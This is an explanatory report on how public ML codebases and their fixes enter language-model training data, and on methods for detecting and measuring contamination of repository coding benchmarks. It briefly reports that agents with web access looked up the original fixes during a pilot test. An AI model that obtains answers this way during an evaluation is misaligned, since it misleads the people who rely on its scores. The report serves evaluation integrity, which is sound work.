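# Training exposure of public machine-learning repositories and continuously refreshed coding benchmarks

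## What is a repository task, and how can a model have seen the answer?

Repository benchmarks test whether an AI system can redo programming work that people have already done. For each task, the benchmark's builders pick a change that programmers made to a real software project, restore the project to its state just before the change, and describe what the change should achieve. An AI agent, which is a language model with tools for opening files, running commands and editing code, then attempts the task. Several recent benchmarks draw on machine-learning (ML) infrastructure, the software that trains and serves AI models, because AI companies and outside researchers want to know how much of AI development AI can take over.

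The projects and their finished changes are public. Language models learn from public text and code, so the answer may already have been in the tested model's training data. Exposure is any earlier contact between a model and a task's text, its solution or the surrounding code. Contamination is the narrower case in which the training data included the task or its solution, which may raise the model's score without improving its skill. Benchmark builders often respond by using tasks newer than the model's training data, and some keep adding new ones as new models appear. How much this helps depends on how a model can encounter an answer, which in turn depends on how public software projects work.

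### Repositories, commits and pull requests

A repository holds a project's files and the record of changes to them. In Git, the system most projects use, that record consists of commits. Each commit stores a set of changes with an author, a date and a short message, and captures an exact state of the whole project that anyone can restore later. A full copy of a Git repository contains the project's entire history, so a tester who copies it carelessly gives the agent commits made after the point where its task begins.

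Large open projects do not let strangers edit the main copy of the code. On GitHub, the website that hosts many of them, a contributor works in a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes with its discussion. The project's maintainers review the changes and may merge them into the main copy. Many pull requests respond to an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. The issue, the proposed code, the reviewers' objections and the final version normally stay on the site for anyone to read. The proposed code becomes readable when the contributor opens the pull request, which may be weeks before the merge.

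### How a merged change becomes a test

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the format that most repository benchmarks follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. For each candidate, they ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the change. They dropped candidates if no test went from failing to passing or if the software would not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks.

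One of these tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user filed an issue reporting that a Sphinx extension wrongly formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on, and the developers merged a fix. The agent receives the text of the issue as its problem statement, along with a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix. It does not see the developers' fix, which serves as the reference and is often called the gold patch (a patch is a file that lists which lines to add and remove).

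The agent also doesn't see the tests, which fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the code before the change and pass once the task is done correctly. Regression tests pass both before and after the change, and they catch patches that fix one thing but break another. When the agent has finished, the graders apply its patch to the snapshot and run both groups. The patch resolves the task only if all the required tests pass, and the resolved rate is the share of tasks resolved.

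Jimenez and colleagues tried the Sphinx task on SWE-Llama, a model they had trained. It edited the right function but wrote the code as though the setting were always on, whereas the reference fix checks the setting first and then copies the approach of a neighbouring function. A test that runs with the setting off exposed the mistake. An agent can solve the problem in its own way, because its patch is not compared with the reference fix line by line.

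Memory could matter so much in these tasks because much of the work is finding the code to change. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has 438,000 lines, while the reference fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files. A model that already associates the issue with a particular function can skip most of the search, even if it has to write the code itself. In 2023 this made little difference to the scores, because even the best model, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened by hand, was 80.9%. It also announces that the company has stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because of contamination.

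Real pull requests also make imperfect benchmark tasks. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, people wrote them to work with one another, and the description, code and tests do not always match. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem statement never mentions that name, so a sound solution that uses a different one fails. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken in this or some other way. Such defects increase the advantage of exposure, because a model that has seen the original change is more likely to supply the unstated name.

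### Why the tasks come from public ML code

One OpenAI test is meant to measure whether models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. The system card for GPT-5.2-Codex (the report on capabilities and safety that accompanies the model's release) describes tasks taken directly from the company's internal pull requests. The agent starts from an OpenAI repository as it stood before the change, works from a description written by a person, and succeeds if it passes the hidden tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 succeeded 59% of the time on Monorepo-Bench, a test of the same design. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Monorepo-Bench as becoming saturated, meaning that scores were getting too close to the ceiling to tell models apart. The company now relies on other internal tests, including a set of 41 real bugs from its own research experiments.

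Because such tasks are confidential, their answers stay off the public web, but outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or run them on another company's model. Researchers outside the laboratories therefore use open projects that do similar work. Megatron-LM trains large models across many processors, and verl handles reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. vLLM and SGLang are serving systems, which run finished models to answer users' requests. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from the first three of these projects, and *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from SGLang.

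The SGLang tasks keep the SWE-bench format but are much larger, with a median reference fix of 553 changed lines across seven files. Williams and colleagues made 53 tasks from 83 merged pull requests, sometimes combining up to six related ones into a single task. They wrote an instruction for each task and ran its hidden tests with and without the reference fix. They admitted a task only if every fail-to-pass test failed and every regression test passed on the untouched repository, and all the tests passed once the fix was applied.

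Public code is only a partial substitute for confidential code. A merged pull request records engineering work that someone had already decided was worth doing. It contains little about choosing an experiment or working out why one went wrong, which OpenAI's set of 41 bugs is meant to capture. For engineering tasks, though, these projects offer an unusually large supply of material. vLLM merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, about 64 a day (Luu, 2026, *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*), and has aimed to release a new version every two weeks since November 2025. A benchmark builder who wants tasks from last month will have plenty of candidates, although most commits are unlikely to make a good task.

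### What a model learns from, and when that stops

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a vast body of text and code and learns to predict what comes next. Each prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. The model gains mostly general knowledge, such as knowledge of programming languages, but it can also learn to reproduce particular passages, especially ones that occur many times in the data. Code from a popular repository occurs many times because people copy it into their own projects and quote it in tutorials.

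Later stages shape what the model does with that knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Repository changes are useful for both because they come with a solution and often with tests that can score the model's attempts. Jimenez and colleagues made SWE-Llama by fine-tuning an existing model on issues and the patches that resolved them. They gathered 19,000 such pairs from 37 projects and made sure that none of those projects appeared in the benchmark. A company that trains on public pull requests without excluding the benchmark's projects may train on the benchmark's own tasks.

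A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer says its training data contains little or nothing. A task is post-cutoff if its reference fix became public after the tested model's training cutoff. A task based on a vLLM change from June 2026 may therefore be post-cutoff for one model, while the next model may have trained on that change. For this reason, a refreshed benchmark regularly adds tasks from recent code changes so that some of them are post-cutoff for current models.

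### Four routes to the answer

The most direct form of exposure is training on the fix itself. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the identifier of a SWE-bench task from the web framework Django and part of its one-line description: logging in should not trigger a database query when the username is missing. The model produced the correct file and function names and the two lines the developers had added, which stop the process early if either the username or the password is missing. A competent programmer could have guessed the username check from the description, but the password check does not follow from it, which suggests that the model had memorised the fix. OpenAI compares this exposure to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorise them, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

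Training on the surrounding codebase gives a model codebase familiarity, which is knowledge of a project's names, layout and conventions rather than memory of one particular fix. In the Sphinx task, a model might have learned from the project's code that the neighbouring function already handled the setting correctly. Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on what the score is for. Human maintainers know their own project too, and for a company that wants help with vLLM, the model's familiarity with vLLM is not a problem. But if the vLLM score is used to estimate performance on a laboratory's confidential code, familiarity could make the model look more capable than it would be there.

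A model may also have trained on earlier public material about the idea behind a task. Before a project adds a feature, someone has usually described the problem in an issue, set out the method in a research paper, or shipped a version in a rival project. Williams and colleagues found some of their candidate tasks by searching the roadmap issues in which SGLang's maintainers announce what they intend to build. Such plans are normally older than the code that implements them, so a model may have seen the design even if the fix is new to it.

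The last route is to look up the fix during the test, which requires no prior training on it. An agent with internet access can visit the project's page and read the merged change. In a pilot that Williams and colleagues ran with web access, all three models retrieved material specific to their tasks from the original project. They ran the main evaluation as a closed-book test, in which the agent cannot access the project's later history or the web, except for a site that hosts model files some tasks need.

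The argument for newer tasks dates from the start of the format in 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues wrote that testing on issues created after a model's training date "ensures that the solution was not included in their training corpus". This holds for the fix itself if the stated cutoff is accurate and covers every stage of training. Dating a task by its merge is less safe than dating it by its issue, because the pull request may have been public for some time before the merge. The argument does not extend to the other routes. A model tested on last week's vLLM change may have trained on years of earlier vLLM code and on the discussion that led to the change, and an agent with internet access can download a new fix as easily as an old one. Which of the four routes does a newer task close, and how much of a model's score can still come through the others?

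## Are public ML repositories and their fixes in frontier training data?

Developers of several open models have published how they gather code for training. Based on these accounts, the data almost certainly includes popular public repositories. The developers collect from GitHub as a whole and seldom list the projects, so readers usually have to infer from the collection rules whether the data includes vLLM or a particular vLLM fix. Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep even those rules mostly confidential. How reliable the inference is depends on whether the data contains finished code, records of individual changes, or practice tasks made from those changes.

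### Finished code

The Stack v2, a public dataset of source code, is unusually well documented. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* how they built it to train the StarCoder2 models. They started from the September 2023 version of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and extracted the latest archived version of every GitHub repository's main branch. A fix merged before that version was captured is in the dataset unless later changes replaced it, but nothing marks it as a fix. In the Django example, the model would be trained on a login function that already stops when the password is missing, without the issue or the older version of the function alongside it.

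Lozhkov and colleagues then removed auto-generated files, near-duplicates, and code under commercial or copyleft licences (the latter require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms). The licence rule would not remove vLLM or Transformers, because both use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Where several repositories held nearly the same file, the team favored the copy from the project with more GitHub stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like), so popular originals were more likely to survive than obscure copies. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset includes over 85% of the repositories behind six common bug-fixing benchmarks.

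There is also direct evidence that training data includes documentation from named ML projects. Lozhkov and colleagues scraped documentation sites including those of TensorFlow, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, the company that maintains Transformers. Such documentation familiarizes a model with a codebase but rarely shows it a particular fix. The team also released the archive identifiers of the source files it used, so anyone can check whether a given file is in the training set.

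Developers keep taking newer snapshots of public code, which can include changes missing from a 2023 archive. The Qwen Team at Alibaba reports in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) that its corpus runs through September 30, 2025. It includes about 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code arranged by repository, so that the model can learn how a project's files depend on one another. The GLM-5 Team, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that it also refreshed its snapshots of the major code-hosting sites, which helped increase its unique code tokens by 28%.

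### Records of changes

A pull-request record is much closer to a benchmark task than a repository snapshot is, because it pairs the description of a problem with the edit that solved it. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they trained on such records during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and later fine-tuning. They collected merged pull requests from GitHub projects with at least five stars, saved each codebase as it stood before the change, and wrote the changes out in two formats.

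The first format, about 50 billion tokens, keeps only the final difference between the old and new code. The model receives the relevant files and the linked issue, or the pull request's title if there is none, and learns to produce the developers' edit. This is almost a SWE-bench task with the reference fix attached. The second format, about 20 billion tokens, keeps the sequence of commits and pairs each commit message with its code change. Yang and colleagues also rewrote some of these sequences as simulated agent sessions, with the commit message as the agent's reasoning and the code change as its action. One fix could therefore appear in the training data several times in different forms.

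More such collections followed in 2026. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes the one NVIDIA used for two of its Nemotron models. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset they built for public release. The largest collection comes from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

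| Source | Pull requests in the training text | Main selection rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lozhkov and colleagues | 3.3 million | Approved or merged; 100 at most from projects with over 1,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Millions | Merged; at least five stars; no more than three or five Python files, depending on the format |
| *GLM-5* | About 10 million, paired with issues | Looser choice of projects than for the previous model, stricter choice of issues |
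| Singhal and colleagues | 12.1 million | Merged; at least ten stars |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 million | Merged; up to five main source files; 2,000 at most per project |
| *K2-Horizon* | 14.6 million, from 2020 to 2024 | Merged into the main branch; one to fifteen files |

The K2 Team wanted its records to read like the work of a coding agent, but pull requests seldom explain how the developer arrived at the change. The team therefore had a language model write a task description, the developer's supposed reasoning before each edit, and a closing summary. The developers wrote all the code in the resulting 14.6 million documents. The team's one printed example comes from a small game with "Hack-2024" in its name. A collection that includes such an obscure project probably also includes the best-known ML repositories.

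Developers have a good reason to train on this material whether or not they recognise a benchmark in it. Zhu and colleagues excluded every SWE-bench repository and still raised their model's resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified by 12.3 percentage points over the standard instruction-tuned version. Their recipe also included fine-tuning on worked repairs, so the gain can't be attributed to the pull requests alone. Singhal and colleagues, who isolated the effect better, found that a mixture of repositories, pull requests and other natural data added less than one point on the same benchmark after full fine-tuning. Most of the improvement appeared only once they included recorded agent sessions. They still kept natural data as the large majority of the mixture, partly because it helped the model keep track of code across many files and edits.

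In their longest run, the model was trained on each pull request about once. A single pass counts as exposure, but word-for-word recall is less likely than after repeated passes.

### What the benchmark filters leave in

Yang and colleagues removed every repository that appears in SWE-bench, which is a sensible precaution for a team that reports SWE-bench scores and is stricter than removing only the benchmark's tasks. But scikit-learn is the only ML library among SWE-bench's 12 projects, so the filter does not remove vLLM, PyTorch or Transformers. A model can therefore have an uncontaminated SWE-bench score even if it trained on years of pull requests from the projects that supply ML infrastructure tasks.

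Other teams' filters have the same gap because those teams also choose what to filter based on the benchmarks they plan to report. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), another project that trains on pull requests, removes samples related to SWE-bench Verified. For their code-edit data, Singhal and colleagues also dropped the repositories behind SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and two other benchmarks. The K2 Team deleted pretraining documents whose text overlapped with benchmark questions, but none of the 27 benchmark entries in the *K2-Horizon* cleanup is a repository benchmark. A filter also cannot cover a benchmark that does not exist yet, and InfraDev and SWE-Serve appeared in 2026, after Yang and colleagues had trained their model.

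Rules about which files a pull request may change may matter more for ML infrastructure than the lists of excluded benchmarks. Yang and colleagues discarded any pull request that touched files other than Python code and two text formats used for documentation. Serving systems such as vLLM also contain code for graphics processors (GPUs) in other languages, so this rule removes many of their performance improvements. The limit of three or five Python files would also exclude a change as large as the median SWE-Serve reference fix, which spans seven files. However, some SWE-Serve tasks combine several pull requests that might pass separately. The K2 Team's limit of fifteen files would allow most changes of that size.

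### Practice tasks

In reinforcement learning, a pull request can become a task that the model attempts many times. For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team restored each repository to its state before the change, deleted the later history, and had a language model write an instruction describing the goal without revealing the solution. A separate agent built an environment for running the project's tests, and the team validated it with the reference fix, much as SWE-bench's builders did. About 64,000 environments met the team's conditions, and the team trained on the best 38,000.

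This setup does not show the model the reference fix, but rewards it whenever its patch passes the tests. Yang and colleagues, who used the same all-or-nothing reward, sampled ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems in every round of training. If one of these tasks later appears in a benchmark, the model has already trained on it, even if it cannot reproduce the developers' code.

Some information from the fix can also reach the model indirectly. When a model failed a task, the K2 Team had it try again with help from a second model that could read the reference fix and the hidden tests. The second model inserted hints into the first model's reasoning without revealing the solution. This raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt from 54% to 73%, and the successful sessions could be used as training examples. In other sessions, the team replayed a project's pull requests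 one after another, which teaches a model how the codebase developed and how to make each change.

The Qwen Team turned recent GitHub pull requests into practice tasks too. It removed pull requests that overlapped with the benchmarks it tests on, but a task made from vLLM or SGLang would not overlap with SWE-bench. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team also planted artificial bugs in the code of existing task collections, including SWE-rebench, and obtained about 800,000 tasks. Solving a planted bug requires a model to work through the real codebase, but does not expose it to any real fix. *GLM-5* describes training on more than 10,000 environments for real-world software engineering.

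### What closed developers disclose

European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists software code among the text in a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include the public web archive Common Crawl and specialised datasets from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Anthropic also ran its own web crawler from March 2024 to July 2026 and lists open-source software among the main kinds of content it collected.

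These statements show that Claude Opus 5 trained on public code, but Anthropic does not name vLLM or any other repository in them, or mention pull requests or benchmark exclusions. The crawler follows website owners' instructions about which pages to avoid, so it may not have read GitHub's pages for individual pull requests. The GitHub datasets could contain the same records, but Anthropic does not describe their contents.

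The dates in the summary complicate the use of newer tasks. Anthropic released the model on July 23, 2026, and acquired some of the training data that month. The datasets have different end dates, and the company does not say which run into July. A vLLM change from June 2026 could therefore be in the data, even if most of the corpus is older. Chats and coding sessions could also be a source when users allow Anthropic to train on them. An engineer who wrote an ML fix with Claude's help could have shared the solution before opening a pull request. The summary does not show that this has happened with a benchmark task, but checking the merge date could not rule it out.

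The Django fix that GPT-5.2 reproduced is stronger evidence about OpenAI's training data than a general description of sources, because it concerns one particular change. But Django is a web framework, and extending this evidence to ML projects assumes that OpenAI collected both kinds of code in much the same way.

### How strong is "almost certainly exposed"?

A current frontier model has almost certainly trained on some version of PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM, because the documented collection methods include popular repositories and developers would have to exclude these deliberately. It is slightly less certain that the model trained on the finished code of a fix merged well before the data was collected, mainly because these repositories change quickly. If maintainers rewrote the function a month after the fix, a snapshot taken after the rewrite would contain only the newer version.

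A model has probably seen the complete pull request for an older change, but this is not almost certain, even when its developer is known to train on such records. In a project with 10,000 eligible pull requests, each would have a 1% chance of selection under the cap that Lozhkov and colleagues used and a 20% chance under the cap that Zhu and colleagues used. vLLM merges changes so quickly that such caps would exclude most of its history. Singhal and colleagues and the K2 Team list no such cap among their rules, so their collections probably include a much larger share. Closed developers do not disclose which approach they take.

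A model may have practiced on a particular ML change during training, but the published numbers suggest this is unlikely. *K2-Horizon* used 38,000 practice tasks, about one for every 380 pull requests in its training text. The K2 Team also favored changes whose tests were easy to run, so Megatron-LM changes that need several GPUs were probably less likely to be chosen. But a laboratory that wants its models to improve at AI development has an obvious motive to build practice tasks from ML repositories such as Megatron-LM.

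## How can one tell that a model has seen a fix, and how much does it help?

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data for a particular fix, so researchers look for traces of it in the model's output or use the project's history to judge whether the data probably included it. Most of these methods are much better at detecting exposure than at ruling it out.

### Getting the model to recite the fix

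The most direct method is to question the model about the task. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each one, for example by writing the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. Where the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

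All three models reproduced details of some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with the least prompting. Given only the identifier of a Django task, it produced much of the task's description, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. This is hard to explain unless it had trained on the task or the original pull request.

Claude Opus 4.5's answer is weaker evidence, though it looks just as striking. Asked about a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the model quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix consists of deleting those lines. They were in Astropy before the change, so the model could have learned them from any earlier copy. GPT-5's question had also already revealed that the change stopped an automatic conversion. The answer shows that the model had memorised part of Astropy, but not necessarily that it had seen the fix.

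Training exposure can also help a model that does not recite the fix. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning describes the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and suggests that the code it was given might predate it. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes. Removing the pull request from the training data would not have prevented this, because later copies of Django also contain the parameter's name.

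OpenAI gives this task as an example from a group of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though they had seemed almost impossible. If the model solved all 31 from memory, that added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500 tasks. But OpenAI explains only this one and does not report how many tasks each model could recite, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no complete word-for-word fix.

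### Asking which file to change

A simpler test gives the model an issue without the code and asks which file needs changing. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) used this test. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that models in that study named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's tasks and up to 53% on files from outside it.

The 53% roughly indicates how well a model can do by guessing and using general knowledge. Issues often mention a module or quote an error message, and many projects arrange their files in similar ways. The extra 23 points suggest that the models knew the benchmark's projects unusually well, but a model could have that knowledge without having seen any of the fixes. The test therefore detects familiarity with a codebase more reliably than contamination, and a high score on vLLM issues could likewise reflect familiarity alone.

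### Checking the project's history

BenchChecker, by Wu and colleagues, first tests whether the model trained on the project at all, then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff.

For the repository test, they look for unusual words that recur in the project's code but rarely appear elsewhere, in places where the preceding code gives little hint of what comes next. They give the model the code up to that word and collect many continuations. If any of them contains the exact word, the probe counts as a hit. A model will score some hits by luck, so they estimate the chance rate, P₀, using projects that it cannot have trained on. If the model scores k hits in n probes, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is:

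p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i probes out of n. With 20 probes and a chance rate of 0.1, luck alone would produce two hits on average. The probability of getting six or more by luck is about 0.011, so six hits would be good evidence that the model trained on the project.

The result depends heavily on the chance rate. If that rate were 0.2, luck would produce six or more hits about one time in five. Wu and colleagues found that a rate of about 0.08 worked best for Python and about 0.2 for Java, whose code is more repetitive and so easier to guess. The formula also treats the probes as independent, but pieces of code from one project often resemble each other, so Wu and colleagues removed near-duplicates. Their actual score gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

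The patch test checks, without querying the model, whether the project's code already contained the fix before the training cutoff. Wu and colleagues take the project's last version before the cutoff, find the code that corresponds to the fix and measure how similar the two are. If the comparison is inconclusive, they copy that code into the task's original snapshot and run the tests. A pass means that the pre-cutoff version contains an equivalent fix, even if the developers had rewritten the original one.

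Wu and colleagues validated the method on three open models trained on The Stack v2, a dataset anyone can inspect. Given one contaminated task and one clean task, BenchChecker would rank them correctly about 90% of the time. Rival methods, which use the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text, did little better than chance. They also can't be used with closed models that return only text.

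Every closed model that Wu and colleagues examined tested positive for every project in the two benchmarks they studied. The labels therefore depended entirely on the patch test, which counted a task as "clean" if its fix had disappeared from the code by the model's cutoff. But the pull request was still on GitHub, and several developers of open models who publish their methods train on such records. BenchChecker even counts more tasks as clean for Claude 4 (174) than for GPT-4 (132), probably because Claude 4's later cutoff gave the projects' developers more time to rewrite the fixes.

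Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. For models trained on full commit histories, they suggest excluding every task from a project that the repository test detects. On SWE-bench Verified, that would leave no tasks for any of the closed models. The distinction between persistent and vanished fixes would be even less useful for vLLM, because its maintainers may soon rewrite a fix while the original remains public in its pull request.

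### Comparing the patches that models write

If a model copies a fix from memory, its patch should look like the reference. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on a benchmark that includes 70 refactoring tasks, which ask the agent to reorganise code without changing what it does. Experts wrote new instructions for these tasks, but the reference solutions come from merged pull requests. The paper measures overlap as the number of added lines that the two patches share, divided by the number of distinct lines in both together, so identical patches score 1.

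Among patches that passed, the average score was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues take this to mean that the models' patches share a third to a half of their lines with the reference, but the score understates the overlap. If two patches each add 100 lines and share 68 of them, they contain 132 distinct lines in total, so the score is 68 divided by 132, or about 0.51. For patches of equal size, the two averages correspond to about 68% and 52% of the lines.

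Even that much overlap can occur without memorization. Refactoring often means moving existing code to a new place, and most of these tasks specify the interface that the new code must have. On test-writing tasks, where programmers have more freedom, the overlap was only 0.08 to 0.11. However, a few patches could be copied without raising the average much. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models can't easily solve the benchmark by reciting fixes, but accept that this does not rule out contamination.

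Repeated attempts add information that a single patch lacks. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each, in separate sessions with no shared memory. The idea is that a model working out a solution will vary its code from one attempt to the next, while a model recalling one will not. Song combined the measurements into a contamination score:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the reference + 0.3 × (1 − diversity) + 0.2 × (1 − spread)

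Diversity measures how much the five patches differ from each other, and spread measures how much their similarity to the reference varies. On the Django login task that GPT-5.2 had recited to OpenAI, all five patches were identical and matched the reference, for a score of 1. The model had seen only the issue and wrote each patch in about five seconds without any analysis, yet all of them fitted the real code and passed the tests. On the Astropy task that Opus 4.5 had recited, Opus 4.6 reasoned about the problem and produced five distinct solutions, for a score of 0.51. This fits the doubt about whether Opus 4.5 had recalled a fix or only old code, although Opus 4.6 may simply remember less.

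The experiment is too small to support Song's suggestion that models either recall a solution perfectly or not at all. Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and genuine tasks, but moved two tasks between the groups because of how the model behaved on them, so the separation is partly a result of the sorting. Identical patches can also result from an easy task. The username issue, as Gemini recited it, already contains the corrected pattern, so a model that has just read the issue could write the same short patch every time without remembering the fix. The model would still need enough familiarity with the codebase to know the file and the lines around the change.

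### Anthropic's memorisation screens

A developer can run such comparisons on thousands of its own models' attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company shared only with selected partners, describes a screen for three versions of SWE-bench. A Claude model compares each patch with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorised it. It looks for signs such as copied code where other solutions were possible, and is instructed to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flags patches whose comments closely match the reference. In one case, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, but at the end seemed to remember the original and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

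Anthropic tried the whole range of probability thresholds for calling a task memorised, because none is obviously right. At each threshold, it removed every task on which any attempt by any of the compared models had a higher memorisation probability, then recalculated the pass rates. A threshold of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead before filtering, in points |
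|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |

Filtering at 0.7 narrowed these leads by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that memorisation does not explain most of the improvement over Opus 4.6. It is weaker evidence about either model's absolute score, since both may benefit from memorisation and the screen catches only memorisation that produces similar text. Anthropic also noticed that the older models' pass rates fell as it returned flagged tasks to the set, while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. It considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged tasks, which the older models had not solved.

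Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without knowing which tasks Anthropic flagged. The blogger ddxgz makes this complaint about the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*. Anthropic's footnote to that release states that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" when the flagged tasks are excluded, but it does not identify them, so outsiders cannot recalculate GPT-5.5's score on the remaining tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues understood Anthropic's headline scores to exclude the flagged tasks, but the footnote reads more like a separate check on scores that include them.

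Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and describes no memorisation screen alongside the result. Such a high score is a reason to suspect memorisation. OpenAI's reviewers had examined 138 difficult tasks from the benchmark and found that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve as written. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Opus 5 fails only about 20 tasks on average, so it must pass at least 62 of the faulty ones. Some may be more solvable than the reviewers thought, and a model that knows a project's conventions can sometimes guess a name the task doesn't state, but these explanations seem unlikely to account for all 62.

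### How far scores fall without the suspect tasks

Wu and colleagues used BenchChecker to recalculate leaderboard scores submitted up to October 2025. They report relative drops, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% drop. For the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, removing the suspect tasks lowered their overall scores by 5.2% to 11.8%. The drops were mostly below 10% on tasks that take a programmer under an hour, but at least 20% for every entry on tasks that take one to four hours.

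The effect was larger on the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark covering several programming languages. Scores fell by about 20% on average for easy tasks and 40% for medium ones, and one entry's overall score fell by 55.9%. Wu and colleagues infer that models rely more on memory as bugs become harder to fix.

The evidence for the hardest tasks is limited. SWE-bench Verified has 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour group, and only 21 or 25 remain after filtering, depending on the model. The leading entry, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, solved 19 of the 42 and 9 of the 25 left after filtering. Two more successes among those 25 would have nearly eliminated the drop. All ten entries show the same pattern, but they were tested on much the same few tasks, and seven of them used models from the Claude 4 family.

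Comparing the clean tasks with the whole benchmark also understates the effect, because the whole benchmark includes the clean tasks. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 solved 25.8% of the suspect tasks and 12.9% of the clean ones. Doubao-Seed solved 81.0% of the suspect tasks and 74.7% of the clean ones.

Those two models are also the ends of the trend that Wu and colleagues describe, in which the drop shrinks from about 40% for models released in 2023 to 5% for models released in 2025. GPT-4, with a drop of 42.5%, is the only 2023 model in the comparison. Doubao-Seed has the smallest drop of the 2025 models, at 5.2%, and the other five range from 8.7% to 14.7%. Part of the decline occurs because the same loss in points is a smaller relative drop for a model with a higher score. In percentage points, GPT-4 lost 9.5 and Doubao-Seed lost 4.1.

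### Are the remaining tasks simply harder?

The clean tasks would be harder than the others even for a model with no memory of either, but all of these comparisons assume the two sets are equally difficult. For Doubao-Seed, one-to-four-hour tasks make up 8.4% of the full benchmark but 14.4% of the tasks left after filtering, so its score would fall even if memory made no difference.

The counts that Wu and colleagues publish can be used to estimate how much of the 4.1-point drop comes from the harder mix of tasks. Doubao-Seed's original success rates were 87% on the shortest tasks, 79% on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes and 45% on tasks of one to four hours. Applying these rates to the new mix gives an expected score of 76.3%, so the harder mix explains about 2.5 of the 4.1 points. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for other models, using the best leaderboard entry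 for each.

| Model and release | All 500 tasks | Tasks left after filtering | Expected from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% (17 of 132) | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% (43 of 129) | 44.1% |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% (122 of 174) | 73.4% |
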